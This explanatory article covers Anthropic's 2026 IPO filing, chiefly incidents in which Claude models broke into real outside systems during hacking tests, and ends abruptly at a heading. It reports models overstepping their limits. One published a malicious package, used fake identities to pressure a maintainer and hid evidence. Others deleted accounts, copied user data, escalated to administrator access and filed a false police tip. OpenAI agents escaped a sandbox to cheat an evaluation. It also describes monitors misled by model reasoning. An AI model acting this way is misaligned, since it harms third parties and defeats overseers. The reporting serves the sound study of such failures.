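# Anthropic's IPO filing: the AI security incidents, the training delay and the chief executive's pay

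## What did Anthropic file, and which of the disclosures were new?

Anthropic, the American artificial intelligence company that develops the Claude models, first sold shares to the public in November 2026. US law requires a company that wants to do this to publish a long account of its business, finances and risks, and Anthropic published its account on 26 October 2026. Three items in it drew attention well beyond the financial press. Four of the company's AI models had entered outside computer systems during security tests, and Anthropic had delayed training a new model for more than a month to guard against theft. The third item was the pay of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, which Reuters had put at $18 million for 2025. The intrusions and the pay figure were already public when the account was published, though headlines tended to present such things as revelations.

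### The S-1 and its confidential draft

An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the public, after which anyone can trade them on a stock exchange. Companies do it mainly to raise money. Selling shares brings in cash without adding debt (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*), and Anthropic already owed $6.2 billion. Before the sale, the company must file a registration statement, usually Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator. The main part of the S-1 is the prospectus, the document given to potential buyers, and people use the two names more or less interchangeably.

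SEC staff review an S-1 to see whether the company has disclosed what the rules require, but they don't judge whether the shares are worth buying. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator had approved the shares or vouched for the accuracy of the prospectus. The descriptions of the intrusions and the delay in the prospectus are therefore Anthropic's own account.

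The same cover directs buyers to the "Risk Factors" section. A risk factor is a passage about something that could harm the business or the shares. A long S-1 mixes events that have already happened with ones that may never happen. AFP's *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (2026) describes risks in Anthropic's filing ranging from the company's conflict with the Trump administration to AI systems acting on their own.

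Companies often submit the first version of an S-1 confidentially. Congress created that option for smaller companies in 2012, and the SEC's staff extended it to companies of every size in 2017. Anthropic was far too big for the 2012 law and relied on the extension. An S-1 discloses a company's revenue, costs and weaknesses, so a company that published one and then dropped its plans would have revealed all of that to its competitors without going public. A confidential draft also lets the company and the SEC's staff settle the text before it is published. The company must make the S-1 public at least 15 days before its roadshow, the round of meetings at which it pitches the shares to large investors.

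### From June to November

On 1 June 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft of its IPO filing, which gave it "the option to go public after the SEC completes its review". The notice didn't include a price, the number of shares or any information about the business. Anthropic issued it under an SEC rule that lets a company announce a planned offering if it keeps to a few basic facts.

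Reuters saw the draft prospectus and published executive pay figures from it on 6 October, in an exclusive that KSL reprinted as *Anthropic's Amodei made $18 million last year*. Anthropic had not yet made the document public, according to *Anthropic IPO filing shows CEO Dario Amodei earned $18M last year* (Stanciuc, 2026), published the same day.

Anthropic filed its S-1 on 26 October. Anthropic (2026) announced that it intended to list on the Nasdaq under the symbol ANT and had not yet set a price range or the number of shares. It could not sell any shares until the S-1 became legally effective.

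This first public version contained financial statements only up to 30 June, and some critics suspected Anthropic of hiding a weak third quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought that unlikely because the quarter had ended 26 days before the filing, too recently for the company to prepare accounts to the standard an S-1 needs. He expected the figures in the next amendment. *Anthropic files S-1 paperwork for blockbuster AI IPO* (Dotson, 2026) also weakens the suspicion, because it reports that the company had already told investors its third-quarter revenue in mid-October.

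Anthropic filed the figures a week later, on 2 November, in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A first amendment usually either answers comments from the SEC's staff or updates the accounts. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) explained that this one updated the accounts. Anthropic also added a warning that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates progress in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules on the safeguards it must have as its models grow more capable. In its next amendment, eight days later, it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

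That second amendment, of 10 November, also carried the first price range. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) gives the terms from the SEC's database as 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, or about $61 billion at the middle of the range. Anthropic filed the amendment exactly 15 days after the public filing, about as soon as the rule on confidential drafts allows. On 18 November it set the price at $83 a share and enlarged the sale to 980 million shares. Trading began the next day, and the price rose.

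### The company and its finances

Anthropic makes its money by selling the use of Claude, mostly to businesses and software developers. By the end of September, more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, Rijo reported. Dario Amodei runs the company with his sister Daniela Amodei, its president, and they founded it with five others. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. The S-1's cover gives that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026) reports the latest figures from the final prospectus. Revenue for the nine months to 30 September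 2026 was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier. Anthropic had committed to spending about $900.9 billion on computing power and infrastructure, about 27 times its revenue for those nine months, with about $70.7 billion due within a year.

Whether Anthropic makes a profit depends on the measure used. ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) put the net loss for the nine months at $104 billion, three times the company's revenue. But $94 billion of that was an accounting adjustment. Anthropic had borrowed through convertible notes, a kind of debt that the lender can exchange for shares. When the shares become more valuable, so do the notes, and accounting rules make the company record the increase as a loss even though it pays out no cash. The operating result, which excludes this effect, was a profit of $974 million in the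 second quarter and a loss of $567 million in the third. Anthropic attributed the third-quarter loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing power bought at short notice, at prices well above those in its long-term contracts, and to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' charitable donations. It was in no danger of running out of money soon. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September.

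Estimates of Anthropic's total value vary with how the shares are counted. Ortutay gave $1.5 trillion at the offering price. Bot Mutiny used the share counts in the second amendment to calculate $916 billion at the bottom of the price range, and $1.24 trillion at the top with employees' options and stock awards included. The higher offering price explains only part of the gap. At $83 a share, $1.5 trillion implies about 18 billion shares, while Bot Mutiny's widest count was about 16 billion.

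### Weights, training and sandboxes

An AI model like Claude is stored as a very large file of numbers, called the model weights, which hold everything the model has learned. A thief who copied the file would have the model without paying to train it, and could run it without the owner's safeguards.

Training sets the model's weights in stages. In pre-training, the first and longest stage, the model predicts the next piece of text across an enormous amount of writing and computer code. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the weights to make the correct text slightly more likely. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal but does not yet behave like a helpful assistant. Training a frontier model, one at the leading edge of what AI can do, can take weeks or months and cost many millions of dollars, according to the prospectus as summarized in EconoTimes'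 *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026).

Reinforcement learning (RL) comes later. The model attempts tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, and earns a reward when it succeeds. Training then adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. The tasks and the simulated computer on which the model attempts them make up an RL environment. Throughout training, the developer saves copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints. Testers can examine a checkpoint while training continues, so a model can take part in a security test long before any customer has used it.

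Testers normally measure a model's hacking ability in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to have no contact with outside systems, so that the model can attack practice targets without harming anyone. In Anthropic's tests, a configuration error had left the internet connection open, so the model's attacks could reach real computers.

### What was already public

Anthropic had disclosed the intrusions well before its S-1 became public on 26 October. It published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* on 30 July, and had reported four incidents by 9 September, when it published a further account. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) nevertheless attributed the news to the filing, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) wrote that the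 prospectus had made such risks part of the information available to potential investors. Investors could already have read about the incidents on Anthropic's website that summer. The filing changed the legal status of the information, because a company can be liable to shareholders for false or misleading statements in an S-1.

The $18 million pay figure was new in October. Private companies have no general duty to publish what they pay their executives, and Reuters presented its 6 October story on the figure as an exclusive. The filing that contained the figure became public twenty days later.

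Of the three disclosures, the training delay is the hardest to classify as new or old. Radar Digital reported it from the prospectus on the day of the filing, and EconoTimes did the same on the first day of trading. Neither mentioned an earlier announcement. The S-1 is therefore the earliest known source, but this doesn't show that Anthropic hadn't disclosed the delay before. The word "reveals" in a headline is poor evidence that a disclosure was new, because Hindustan Times also used it for intrusions that Anthropic had described in July. The public filing date doesn't firmly establish when the information first came out either, because journalists were already reading the prospectus in early October. It would also be hard to search Anthropic's earlier statements for the delay because, according to Radar Digital, the company gave neither its date nor the name of the model.

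EconoTimes reports that Anthropic delayed the pre-training of a new frontier base model while it strengthened its protection against theft of the weights. Hindustan Times makes a second error in calling this a "month-long AI training pause", which suggests that Anthropic stopped a training run already under way, perhaps because the model had done something alarming. The delay lasted more than a month, and the model's behavior could not have caused it because the model did not yet exist.

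Anthropic did stop some training, but in response to the behavior of existing models. Radar Digital reported that after the intrusions the company suspended certain cybersecurity tests and temporarily shut off the reinforcement learning environments it considered riskier. These measures probably help explain why a reader who saw both stories in one document thought there had been a single halt.

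## How did Claude models come to enter outside computer systems during tests?

All four intrusions happened during hacking tests of a kind Anthropic runs before releasing a model. The models attacked computers because they were instructed to, but some of the computers they reached belonged to real organisations. Anthropic took months to notice the earliest cases.

### The tests and the open connection

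The tests were capture-the-flag exercises. The model receives a fictional scenario, for example that it works for a made-up company and is attacking that company's internal systems. It has to break into a target machine and retrieve hidden text, the "flag", by whatever method it can find. Anthropic has run tests like these since February 2025 to learn how good a model is at hacking before deciding what safeguards to release it with. Outside partners supply some of the tests, and one partner, Irregular, built all four exercises in which Claude models entered real systems.

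In each exercise, the prompt (the written instructions the model starts from) stated that Claude had no internet access. But a configuration error had left the connection open, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding between the two companies.

The prompts also didn't say which systems belonged to the exercise or where Claude could look for the flag. That would hardly matter in a sealed environment, where there would be nothing else to attack. But the connection was open, and a model that reached outside systems had no instruction to stop. Anthropic thought Claude would probably never have gone onto the internet if the prompt had specified which systems were in scope.

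Anthropic had deliberately switched off the safeguards that come with its released models, mainly classifiers, which are filters that check a model's inputs and outputs and block hacking work. The tests were meant to measure what the models could do without these safeguards, and a hacking test can't really run with such filters on. Anthropic later ran the filters over the transcripts of three of the incidents and found that they would have ended each session near the start, probably because the instructions themselves described an attack. The models kept their ordinary safety training.

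The models involved were Claude Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.7, an internal research model and an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6. Together they made seven runs, each of which was one model's attempt at one exercise. Opus 4.7 made four of them, all against the same company. In each run, a single copy of the model did roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, with no person replying between steps. The longest of the three transcripts that Anthropic studied closely has more than 2,000 steps, such as running a command.

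A person watching the runs would have had plenty of time to intervene. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company monitored only some high-risk tests as they ran, and mostly ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

That document, published on 31 August, also sets out new rules for outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Testers must check that the environment is sealed before every test, confirm that the exercise has a solution, monitor the model in real time and state in the prompt which systems are off limits. They should also phrase the limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). A model that is given only the claim and finds a working connection can see that the claim was wrong, or decide that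 the connection must be fake, but it has not been told to stay off the internet.

### Mythos 5 and the malicious package

Mythos 5's task was to hack a fictional company. About 30 actions into a run of 1,881, it used login details found in the exercise to reach the internet. It had also read a document suggesting that someone at the company regularly installed a certain piece of software from PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious package there that would steal the person's login details once installed. Anthropic doesn't know whether Irregular intended this as the solution, but finds it plausible. If the simulation had worked properly, the package would have gone to a fake PyPI and harmed nobody.

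Publishing the package took up most of the run. Mythos 5 needed a PyPI account, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. It couldn't find a free number, so it tried to get money for one by using credentials for online payment services and searching for cryptocurrency, but that failed too. It eventually found another email provider, registered with PyPI and published the package, more than 1,300 actions after settling on the plan. Anthropic thought a human competitor would probably have realised by then that this was no longer an exercise. Mythos 5 had raised that possibility early on, in the reasoning it writes out before acting, but then persuaded itself otherwise.

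PyPI's security systems removed the package within an hour. (Anthropic first reported about 90 minutes in its September account and corrected it a day later, so both figures are still being cited.) By then, 15 outside machines had installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security vendors, which routinely install new packages in sealed environments to check them for malicious code. If that is right, no ordinary user installed the package.

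The package still did damage. One vendor's scanner leaked its own login details while installing it, and Mythos 5 used them to enter the vendor's live database. The vendor had nothing to do with the exercise, and Mythos 5 had no indication that it existed when publishing the package. Neither of Anthropic's accounts describes what the database held. Mythos 5 then began preparing another malicious package, but the session timed out before it finished.

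### Opus 4.7 and the company with the same name

Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a particular user of a fictional company's chat app. It attacked the correct target for about 1,800 actions without success. It then searched for anything else belonging to the fictional company and found a real company with a nearly identical name, whose web application was reachable over the internet. Irregular had picked the fictional name, apparently without noticing that a real website used it. In all four runs, Opus 4.7 mistook the real company for the fictional one.

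Anthropic examined the most aggressive of the four runs in detail. Within about 100 actions of finding the company, Opus 4.7 had downloaded the email addresses of all the application's users (433, by its count). It had also read user data, found secrets stored in the system, deleted a user's account and copied users' chat histories. It stopped when the company's system no longer responded.

Unlike Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 never mistook the target for a simulation. In its written reasoning, it called the site a real website almost as soon as it got there, but it assumed that the real company was part of the exercise. According to the July account, the model recognised that the system was real in all four runs and did not stop for that reason in any of them.

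In July, Anthropic ranked this incident's impact as the most serious of the three it described. Its July report mentioned stolen credentials and access to several hundred rows of live data, but not the deleted account or the chat histories, which Anthropic added in September. News coverage from the summer therefore gave too mild a picture of what happened to this company. In September Anthropic said the Mythos 5 incident worried it most, but it was then comparing what each incident suggested about the model. Its July ranking, which compared the harm done, had not changed.

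During the attack, Opus 4.7 found signs that others had already been inside the company's system, including a user account whose email address began with "ctf", the usual abbreviation for capture the flag. The signs remain unexplained, but Anthropic suspects that other AI instances left them. If so, those instances came either from other runs of the same exercise or from someone else's test that had also gone wrong and reached the same company.

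### The research model that stopped

The internal research model is a general-purpose model that Anthropic considers about as capable as Mythos 5. It began its exercise as intended, attacking machines that it reached through a gateway. But partway through the exercise, the environment automatically shut down the target machine when it reached its 24-hour limit, which left the model with a task it could not complete.

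The Claude model went looking for the missing target and ended up on the internet. It tested at length whether the internet was real, writing about 50,000 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning, and wrongly concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet.

The model decided that nothing around it was real and scanned the network addresses near its old target in case one of them held the flag. It scanned roughly 9,000 targets, according to Anthropic. It took the machines it found for exercises set for other competitors and tried to break into several of them. It got into one company's system, downloaded files and installed a script for controlling the machine remotely. Then it recognised the name of a real company, wrote that the company was out of scope and ended the attack.

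The September account originally said that the model had entered several neighbouring systems. Anthropic corrected this on 10 September to say that the model had tried to enter several and succeeded with one.

This is the only one of the four incidents in which a model stopped its attack because it had concluded that the target was real. It stopped more than 450 actions after the break-ins began, and may have done so by chance. When Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model reached that conclusion, the model backed off within the next ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

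### How Anthropic found the intrusions

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment and broken into another company. This prompted Anthropic to begin reviewing its own hacking tests on 23 July. It halted all of them the same day, after finding transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. By 24 July it had identified three incidents among 141,006 runs, the earliest dating from April. It notified Irregular and the three affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. By then it had made contact with two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

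Anthropic had used an AI agent to search the records, but the agent missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The transcripts contained a fourth incident, from about seven months earlier in January, in which the early Opus 4.6 checkpoint gained administrator access to an outside machine.

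Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is decent evidence that the company hasn't overlooked another case as severe, although the reviewer was a Claude model and an earlier automated search had missed one.

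Nearly everything known about these incidents comes from Anthropic. It released the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check its account of that incident. It withheld the other transcripts in July to protect the organisations that the models had attacked. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents, with access to transcripts and staff, for an initial eight weeks.

### The British tests of Mythos 5

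Mythos 5 was also behind most of the misconduct in a case separate from the PyPI incident. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, disclosed this case on 4 August. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking challenge that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, an AI agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

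The two GPT-5.6 Sol actions came from a single run. The rest came from nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, about one in five. That rate is high, but the runs weren't independent. Most of the behaviour grew out of one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts and files it had left behind.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a publicly used open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented online identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. Mythos 5 also sent files and messages to real people to try to get them or their AI coding tools to run what it had written.

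AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July and shut down the runs within about an hour. AISI investigated and found no resulting real-world harm, but it admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

Anthropic left this case out of its September account and said it would assess it separately. The main difference from Irregular's exercises is the internet connection, which in those exercises was open by mistake, although the models had been told there was none. AISI gave the models internet access on purpose, so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. It did find that a faulty prompt in some runs had led the model to think the challenge had no legitimate solution. In Anthropic's four incidents, Claude gained unauthorised access to someone else's systems, whereas AISI mostly describes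 attempts, the most serious of which failed.

Leaving the case out is reasonable, but it affects how some of Anthropic's statements read. The September account says that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions or coordinate with other agents. Both statements apply to the four incidents in Irregular's exercises. Between 25 and 28 July, just after Anthropic had halted its own hacking tests, Mythos 5 hid evidence of its actions in AISI's tests and left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge.

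### The Philadelphia police tip

At least one news report on Anthropic's S-1 opened with a message that a Claude model had sent to a police tip form in Philadelphia. That incident is separate from the four. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent the message on 18 July during an automated test unrelated to hacking. Its job was to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page concerned an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it might have seen someone matching the description near the scene, although the page contained no description of a suspect.

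Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data or buy anything, but hadn't forbidden it to submit forms. The police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, told the police on 7 October and published a report two days later. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable".

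Haiku 4.5 lied in a submission about a murder, using a form that any member of the public could have filled in. This was serious, but it wasn't an intrusion.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes cases that Anthropic considers significantly less severe than the incidents it reported in July and September, and that it says had minimal impact. In one, a Claude model exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server. Bot Mutiny identifies the model as Claude Mythos Preview and the server as a university's machine. In another, Mythos 5 used access tokens from a state agency's public dashboard to query a database without paying the required fee. The figure of four therefore counts only the serious intrusions in hacking tests, not every time a Claude model has got into something it shouldn't have.

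### Similar intrusions by other companies' models

Anthropic's competitors have had similar incidents, and OpenAI's was larger. In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to cheat on an evaluation (Kahn and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*). The models were running as about 1,200 separate agents, according to Greenblatt (2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The agents worked in separate sandboxes but shared a message board that nobody had authorised. They found a way to cheat within four hours and spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it. To get out, OpenAI's models had to exploit a previously unknown software flaw. The Claude models each worked alone and used a connection that someone had left open. Google's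 case looks more like Anthropic's. During a security test in May, its Gemini model guessed its way into the websites of three real companies. Google says the model stopped each time, but according to Bot Mutiny's summary of a report in The Verge, the company disclosed nothing until the Wall Street Journal approached it.

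## How did one model use a stored password to become an administrator?

The earliest of the four intrusions happened in January 2026 but was the last that Anthropic discovered. During a hacking exercise, an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 first tried to give up, then got onto an outside organisation's machine, found a file containing a password and used the password to gain administrator access. Anthropic made the case public on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

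The Opus 4.6 checkpoint's case is almost certainly one of those in the prospectus. Radar Digital reported that the prospectus disclosed four AI models entering outside systems during security tests, and the September assessment also lists four models, but only if the checkpoint is included.

### A target that disappeared

The checkpoint's exercise was different from the other three but ran in the same environment, built by Irregular. The model gave its target machine a network address that another machine was already using. Machines use these addresses to find each other, so messages stop arriving reliably when two machines share one. The target became unreachable, and the model could no longer retrieve the flag. Anthropic describes this as an accident.

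The model recognised the problem and tried to end the exercise with a command. The command failed because of a configuration error in the harness, the software that passes a model's commands to the test machines and returns the results. The model tried to give up seven more times, but the session continued.

This error was separate from the one that left the internet connection open. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argued that the incidents show a problem in the supply of tests, not four independent model failures, because the same partner built all four exercises. The failed command doesn't quite fit that argument, because Anthropic says the harness is its own.

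A working command for ending the task might have prevented the intrusion. Anthropic didn't test this with the Opus 4.6 checkpoint, but it did replay a run in which the internal research model's target had also vanished partway through. New instructions told the model it could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason, and it then gave up every time within four steps of finding its target gone. The checkpoint was an older and differently trained model, so it might not have behaved the same way, but it had at least shown an intention to stop.

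Anthropic's August rule that testers must confirm an exercise has a solution would probably not have helped in either case, because both exercises became impossible only after they had started. But the reasoning behind it does apply. Anthropic explained that when the target is offline, agents often look for other ways to complete a challenge, which makes them more likely to leave the intended area.

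### From a password to administrator access

The model first tried to reach its lost target by other routes within the exercise. When those failed, it explored its surroundings and found the same way out to the internet that the research model had used in its own incident. It then found an outside organisation's machine and wrote that it believed the organisation was part of the exercise. It found the file with the password on that machine.

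Most computer systems give each account a set of permissions. An ordinary account can open its own files and run the programs its user needs, so an intruder who gets into one can do only limited damage. An administrator can usually read other people's files, install software, create accounts and change security settings. Administrators can often alter the logs too, which makes it harder for the owner to work out what an intruder did. Security specialists call the move from a limited account to a more powerful one privilege escalation.

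A stored password can make that move very easy. A system that relies on passwords checks whether the password is correct, not who enters it. People may leave a password in a file so that an automated program can log in when nobody is there to type it, or because they wrote it down while setting up a machine and forgot to delete it. Anyone who can read the file then has all the access the password gives, even if the software has no flaw. Organisations therefore try to keep passwords in encrypted stores and to require a second check, such as a code sent to a phone, for powerful accounts.

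Once it had administrator access, the model collected more login details, changed the system's settings to make access easier, and read personal information about one person connected with the organisation. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* refers to changed "account settings", but Anthropic describes changes to the system's settings, which could be broader.

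Changing the settings may have been the most harmful step, because it could have left the machine more exposed to other intruders long after the run ended. Anthropic doesn't say what the change was, whether anyone had reversed it by the time the company contacted the owner, or whether the model used the extra login details anywhere else. A graphic in the assessment mentions "third parties", but the full account describes one machine and one affected party.

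The run stopped when the model used up its token budget, the limit on how much text it could process. Neither the model nor a person ended the attack.

### What the model wrote about the machines it attacked

The Opus 4.6 checkpoint treated the machines it was attacking as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning passages, and it did not question whether it had permission in any of them. Unlike Mythos 5 and the research model, it never described its surroundings as a simulation.

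Only three passages, about 1% of the total, suggested that a machine might be unrelated to the exercise. In one of them, at action 904, the model wrote that the machines it had found were probably not part of its challenge and could be random cloud computers. Seven actions later, it wondered whether an address belonged to another unrelated server and whether it could get in with login information it had captured. By action 1,271, it had decided that this was probably a hacking exercise after all, because all the machines had started up at the same time. That is weak evidence, since companies also start groups of machines together.

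Anthropic also questioned the model about the incident by cutting the transcript off at a chosen point and inserting a question as if a person had interrupted the run. When asked what the machines were, the model said in 79% of its answers that someone had built them for the exercise. In the rest, it said they belonged to a real organisation that had agreed to take part. It never said they most likely belonged to an unrelated organisation, and it always said it was authorised to attack them.

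These answers match the written reasoning, but both are the model's own account of itself. Anthropic relied on the same kind of evidence in July, when it reported that its models believed the real systems were part of the exercise. In September it wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. For the three incidents reported in July, it later ran other experiments, such as replaying the transcripts with altered evidence. It has not done this for the January case, so the claim that the checkpoint sincerely believed the machines were part of the exercise rests on the kind of evidence Anthropic warned about in September.

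### Why the case went unnoticed until August

In January there was little chance anyone would notice, because Anthropic reviewed only a sample of the transcripts from most tests. It began a company-wide security effort in early April but later acknowledged that this work had missed evaluations, especially those run in outside partners' environments.

The July review that followed OpenAI's disclosure was a better opportunity to find the January run. To get through 141,006 runs quickly, staff used an agentic search, in which an AI agent decides where to look and what to follow up. This is much faster than applying the same check to every record, but it may not cover everything. The January run was among the transcripts the agent missed.

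Reports differ on where the mistake happened. Muncaster (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, wrote that the agent missed the case while scanning the 141,000 transcripts. SecurityWeek wrote that the review missed a separate batch. The second version fits Anthropic's account better. Anthropic wrote that the missed transcripts "also turned out to have internet access", which suggests it hadn't included them among the 141,006. If so, the agent missed the January transcript because it never read it.

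The delay affected more than the organisation whose machine the model had entered. The research model later left its exercise by the same route, apparently in June 2026, the date mentioned in its written reasoning. If someone had read the January transcript soon after the run, Anthropic and Irregular could have closed that route months before the research model found it. The missing case also made the July report misleading about how long the problem had existed, because Anthropic had dated the earliest incidents to April.

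By 9 September Anthropic had notified all the affected parties, including the organisation from the January case and the one it had not yet managed to reach in July. It hasn't named the January organisation or said when it got in touch, but this can't have been before August, so the organisation waited at least six months for the warning. The Next Web pointed out that laws requiring companies to report incidents apply from the moment a company knows about one, so a company that doesn't search its records may have nothing to report.

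### What the search of 481 million transcripts can rule out

The wider search covered about 3,400 times as many transcripts as the July review. They included all those from Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies its models' most dangerous abilities, and the logs of subagents, which are AI agents that do part of a task for another agent. Anthropic already knew about all four incidents when the search began, although The Next Web's headline suggests that it needed the search to find them.

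The first stage looked for traces such as web addresses and public network addresses. It passed only a small share of the transcripts on to Claude for review:

9.2 million ÷ 481 million ≈ 0.019, or about 1.9%

About one transcript in 52 got a closer look, which left out roughly 472 million. That is less worrying than it sounds, because a model that attacks an outside machine normally has to specify the machine somewhere in its commands, and the first stage searched for that kind of trace. The second stage was probably more likely to miss a serious intrusion, because Claude had to pick out harmful activity from millions of transcripts that mostly mentioned the internet for harmless reasons.

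The search found the four known incidents again, which is encouraging, but four cases are a small test. A search that caught only half of all serious intrusions would still find all four about one time in 16. Anthropic also knew what these incidents looked like before it began, so they were probably easier to find than an unfamiliar kind of incident.

There is also some evidence that a transcript can mislead a Claude reviewer. Anthropic tested one of its monitoring systems, which also uses Claude, on the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged only around 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning convinced it that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed that reasoning from the transcript, the monitor flagged about half. The wider search did find the Mythos 5 run, so its reviewers did better than this monitor, but they could still have accepted a false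 explanation in another transcript.

The result also depends on what Anthropic counted as severe. Anthropic wrote that its wider search found "no other cases of similar or worse severity", a narrower claim than Muncaster's report that it found no cases beyond the four. A month later the company disclosed a group of lesser incidents, including the false tip to the Philadelphia police. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*, adds that Claude agents had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a US State Department form, citing the New York Times. The department processed none of them. The search therefore makes another intrusion as serious as the four unlikely, at least in the records it covered, but it did not count everything Claude models had done on the internet without permission.

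### How serious Anthropic considers the case

Anthropic's preliminary view is that the January incident was no more severe than the other three. Later in the assessment it says it is less concerned about this one, mainly because the model tried to abandon the task when it found the target unreachable, and kept trying to do so later. Anthropic adds that its training has changed considerably since then, so the checkpoint's behaviour may be a poor guide to how newer models behave.

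The model's attempts to give up count partly in its favour. A broken exit command kept the session running, but that didn't oblige the model to break into anything. It could have kept reporting that its target was gone, but instead it took over a machine after barely considering who owned it.

The January case looks less harmful than the Opus 4.7 attack, which exposed the data of hundreds of users. Anthropic mentions personal information about only one person. But this is the only one of the four cases in which Anthropic reports that a model gained administrator access, and the affected organisation went the longest without a warning.

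Anthropic has also studied this case much less than the others. It found the transcript later, and the model was an unfinished version of an older one, trained on a very different mix of tasks. The company read the model's reasoning and questioned it, but did not replay the case with newer models or test whether the safeguards on released products would have blocked the attack. In its investigation, METR may yet examine the January run as closely as Anthropic has examined the other three.

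## Did the models misbehave, or were the tests badly built?

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic put most of the blame on the way the tests had been set up. On 9 September, it concluded that the models had misbehaved too, Mythos 5 worst of all. The later conclusion is based on far more evidence and is well supported for Mythos 5. The set-up explains rather more of Opus 4.7's behaviour than of Mythos 5's.

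### The July explanation

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) uses "alignment" to mean that a model reliably acts as intended and respects its limits. In July Anthropic called the intrusions "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". On this view, the people and software running the tests were mainly at fault, and the models acted more or less sensibly on false information.

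The argument had some merit. The prompts stated that there was no internet access, so a model that found a website had a reason to think someone had built it for the exercise. Designers of hacking exercises often add realistic details, so a convincing website was weak evidence that it was real. The models were following instructions to attack, and Anthropic saw no run in which a model pursued a goal of its own.

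Anthropic also noticed a hopeful difference between the oldest and newest of the three models then known to be involved. Opus 4.7, the oldest, carried on after recognising that a system was real, while the internal research model, the newest, stopped. Anthropic warned that three cases were too few to show that more advanced models behave better. The pattern soon looked even weaker, because the research model rarely stopped when Anthropic replayed the same moment.

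Even in July, the explanation fitted Mythos 5 badly. The model had written that publishing its package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay", and then decided for two poor reasons that the internet was fake. It didn't recognise the certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for the identity of websites, although they were genuine. It also took the systems' 2026 date as proof that someone had staged the environment, when it really was 2026. Anthropic said the lengths the model went to fell short of ideal behaviour whatever it believed, but kept its overall verdict.

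### Why Anthropic revised it

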